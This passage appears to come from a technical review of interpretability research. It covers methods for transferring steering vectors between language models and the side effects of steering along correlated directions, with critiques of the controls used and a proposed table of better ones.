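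Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, transferred individual vectors between models of the same family. Their method has three steps:

1. Select the same 100,000 tokens in both models and collect their unembedding vectors, which determine how strongly an activation favours each token.
2. Use least squares to fit a linear map A from the source model's vectors to the target model's.
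3. Apply A to the source's steering vector and add the result to the target's activations.

Lee and colleagues transferred steering vectors between models that share a tokenizer but can have different widths. In Llama 3 models, they tested vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, by measuring how likely the model was to choose the answer showing the behaviour in two-choice questions. As steering strength varied, the transferred vectors usually changed this probability much as the target model's own vectors did. In GPT-2 models, they used 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, and transferred vectors usually reduced it about as much as the models' own vectors.

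A map fitted to the output vocabulary can work on earlier layers because each layer adds to the residual stream. If a vector added at an earlier layer points towards a token's unembedding vector, its effect can persist to the final layer and make that token more likely. This may account for much of the toxicity result. Some of the tokens nearest to the toxicity vectors were swear words, so subtracting such a vector could reduce toxicity just by making those words less likely. The two-choice test is harder to explain this way because the order of the answers varied, so a fixed preference for "(a)" or "(b)" would not consistently favour the behaviour.

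Lee and colleagues compared the transferred vectors with the target's own vectors, and in GPT-2 they also compared them with no steering. They did not report results for random directions of the same length or for maps fitted to mismatched tokens, which would show how much of the effect depends on the correspondence between vocabularies. The steering tests also left out Gemma 2, whose models had less similar token embeddings.

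### Directions described by shared prompts

The May 2026 study *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* transfers directions between models from different developers. It uses 300 shared prompts, called anchors. For each model, the researchers centre the anchors' activations and rescale them to length 1, giving a matrix Â with one row per anchor. A behaviour's direction v then has the coordinates

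c = Âv

which are its cosines with the 300 anchor activations when v has length 1. The researchers average these coordinates over several source models. To rebuild the direction in an unseen model u, they add up that model's anchor activations, weighted by the average coordinates:

v_rebuilt = Â_uᵀ c

Rebuilding the direction therefore requires no labelled examples of the behaviour in the unseen model. Across ten behaviours, the average cosine similarity of the coordinates was 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between Gemma and those four.

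These cosines depend heavily on variance. For two directions u and v in one model, the dot product of their anchor coordinates is uᵀÂᵀÂv, and ÂᵀÂ is roughly proportional to the covariance matrix of the rescaled anchors. Suppose two models have one matching component with variance 100 and unrelated components with variance 1. If each model's direction has only 4% of its squared length along the matching component, their anchor coordinates still have a cosine of 0.81, so a high cosine can come from a small shared part. The study's plots group directions by behaviour, so some of the agreement is specific to the behaviour, but the average cosine between different behaviours would be a useful baseline.

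Rebuilding has the same bias. Even when the source and target are the same model, it gives ÂᵀÂv instead of v, which enlarges the high-variance parts of the direction. If v is an equal mixture of two components with variances 4 and 1, the rebuilt direction has a cosine of 0.86 with v.

The main steering test used Mistral-7B as the unseen model and compared the rebuilt directions with Mistral's own directions and a random direction. The table shows how much each measure changed between pushes of −5 and +5.

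| Measure | Rebuilt direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, original test set | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| Refusal, JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| Refusal, XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.23 | +0.50 | +0.07 |
| Anger minus joy | +0.53 | +1.17 | −0.12 |

This is good evidence that the rebuilt directions contain information relevant to the behaviours. They were usually less effective than Mistral's own, especially for sentiment and emotion. On the bias test, neither the rebuilt directions nor Mistral's own produced a clear increase or decrease.

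"Refusal" here means the share of responses that a safety classifier judged safe, so an irrelevant or garbled answer could count as a refusal. This matters because pushes of this strength can disrupt the model. On mathematics questions, accuracy fell from 64% to 3% with a rebuilt mathematics direction at +5, to 7% with Mistral's own, and to 14% with a random direction. But the random direction barely changed refusal, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain the refusal results.

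The study used only one random direction as a control, so it can't estimate how much the effects of random directions vary. It also didn't test transfer without alignment. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have a width of 4,096, so the researchers could have added Llama's direction to Mistral unchanged.

### Side effects and cosine similarity

If two directions in one model have high cosine similarity, steering along one should also move activations along the other. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, tested this with 28 directions in Gemma 3 token embeddings, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly. They moved a word's vector along one direction by 35% of the vector's length, then rescaled it to its original length. They asked the model to choose between antonyms for all the other directions, using 301 words in total.

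Making "winter" more beautiful, for example, also made the model more likely to associate it with kindness. These off-target effects were larger for pairs of directions with higher cosine similarity. In the 1B model, they averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. The relationship also held in the 12B and 27B models, but the effects were smaller. The results for Llama and Qwen were somewhat weaker.

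Geometry predicts this pattern. Pushing a word vector by α along direction u moves it by α cos(u, v) along direction v, before its length is restored. If the push is 0.35 of the vector's length and the cosine is 0.3, the unintended movement along v is about 0.1 of that length.

Related meanings could also produce this pattern. The cosines between directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlations between people's ratings on the same scales. A model that treats a word as more beautiful might therefore also treat it as kinder, even if it reads the two properties from perpendicular directions. To separate these explanations, a researcher could remove the part of the beauty direction that lies along the kindness direction and repeat the push. Any remaining effect on kindness would have to come from later computation or another direction.

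The experiment concerns pairs of directions in one model's embeddings, and it supports using their cosines to predict side effects there. A cosine between two models' PC1s would not support the same prediction unless the models shared coordinates.

### What a successful transfer leaves open

The formula α cos(u, v) also explains why a poorly aligned vector can work. If a transferred vector has a cosine of 0.3 with the direction the target model uses, a push 3.3 times as long produces the same movement along that direction as a perfectly aligned vector would. It also produces a perpendicular movement more than three times as large as the movement along that direction, with unpredictable effects. McCann's unaligned vectors changed other Pythia models' outputs more than the original model's, so a large effect does not necessarily mean that a transfer succeeded. The gain of only 2.1 percentage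 points from own-language steering suggests that a low cosine does not guarantee a large difference in effect either.

Two models may also respond to corresponding vectors through different mechanisms. Adding the vector could make refusal words more likely in one model and change how later attention heads process the request in another. Adding a vector tests whether a model can respond to it, while removing that direction from the model's normal activations tests whether the model relies on it. Tracing which later components respond would help to compare the mechanisms.

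A transfer test needs controls for simpler explanations:

| Control | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Many random directions of the same length | Whether any push of that size has a similar effect |
| Lengths matched relative to the target's usual activations | Whether one vector works better only because it is stronger |
| The source vector added without alignment, if widths match | Whether the alignment contributes anything |
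| A map fitted to shuffled tokens or prompts | Whether the correct correspondence matters |
| A transferred vector for another behaviour | Whether the effect is specific to the behaviour |
| The target's own vector | How strong an effect is achievable |

Each comparison should include several strengths and a measure of general ability, such as accuracy on unrelated questions. For the anchor method, ordinary random directions are also too easy a control, because their length is spread over thousands of mostly low-variance directions, while a rebuilt vector lies more along high-variance ones. A fairer control would shuffle the 300 coordinates among the anchors before rebuilding, then match the length. The shuffled vectors would still lie more along high-variance directions but would lose the correspondence between prompts.
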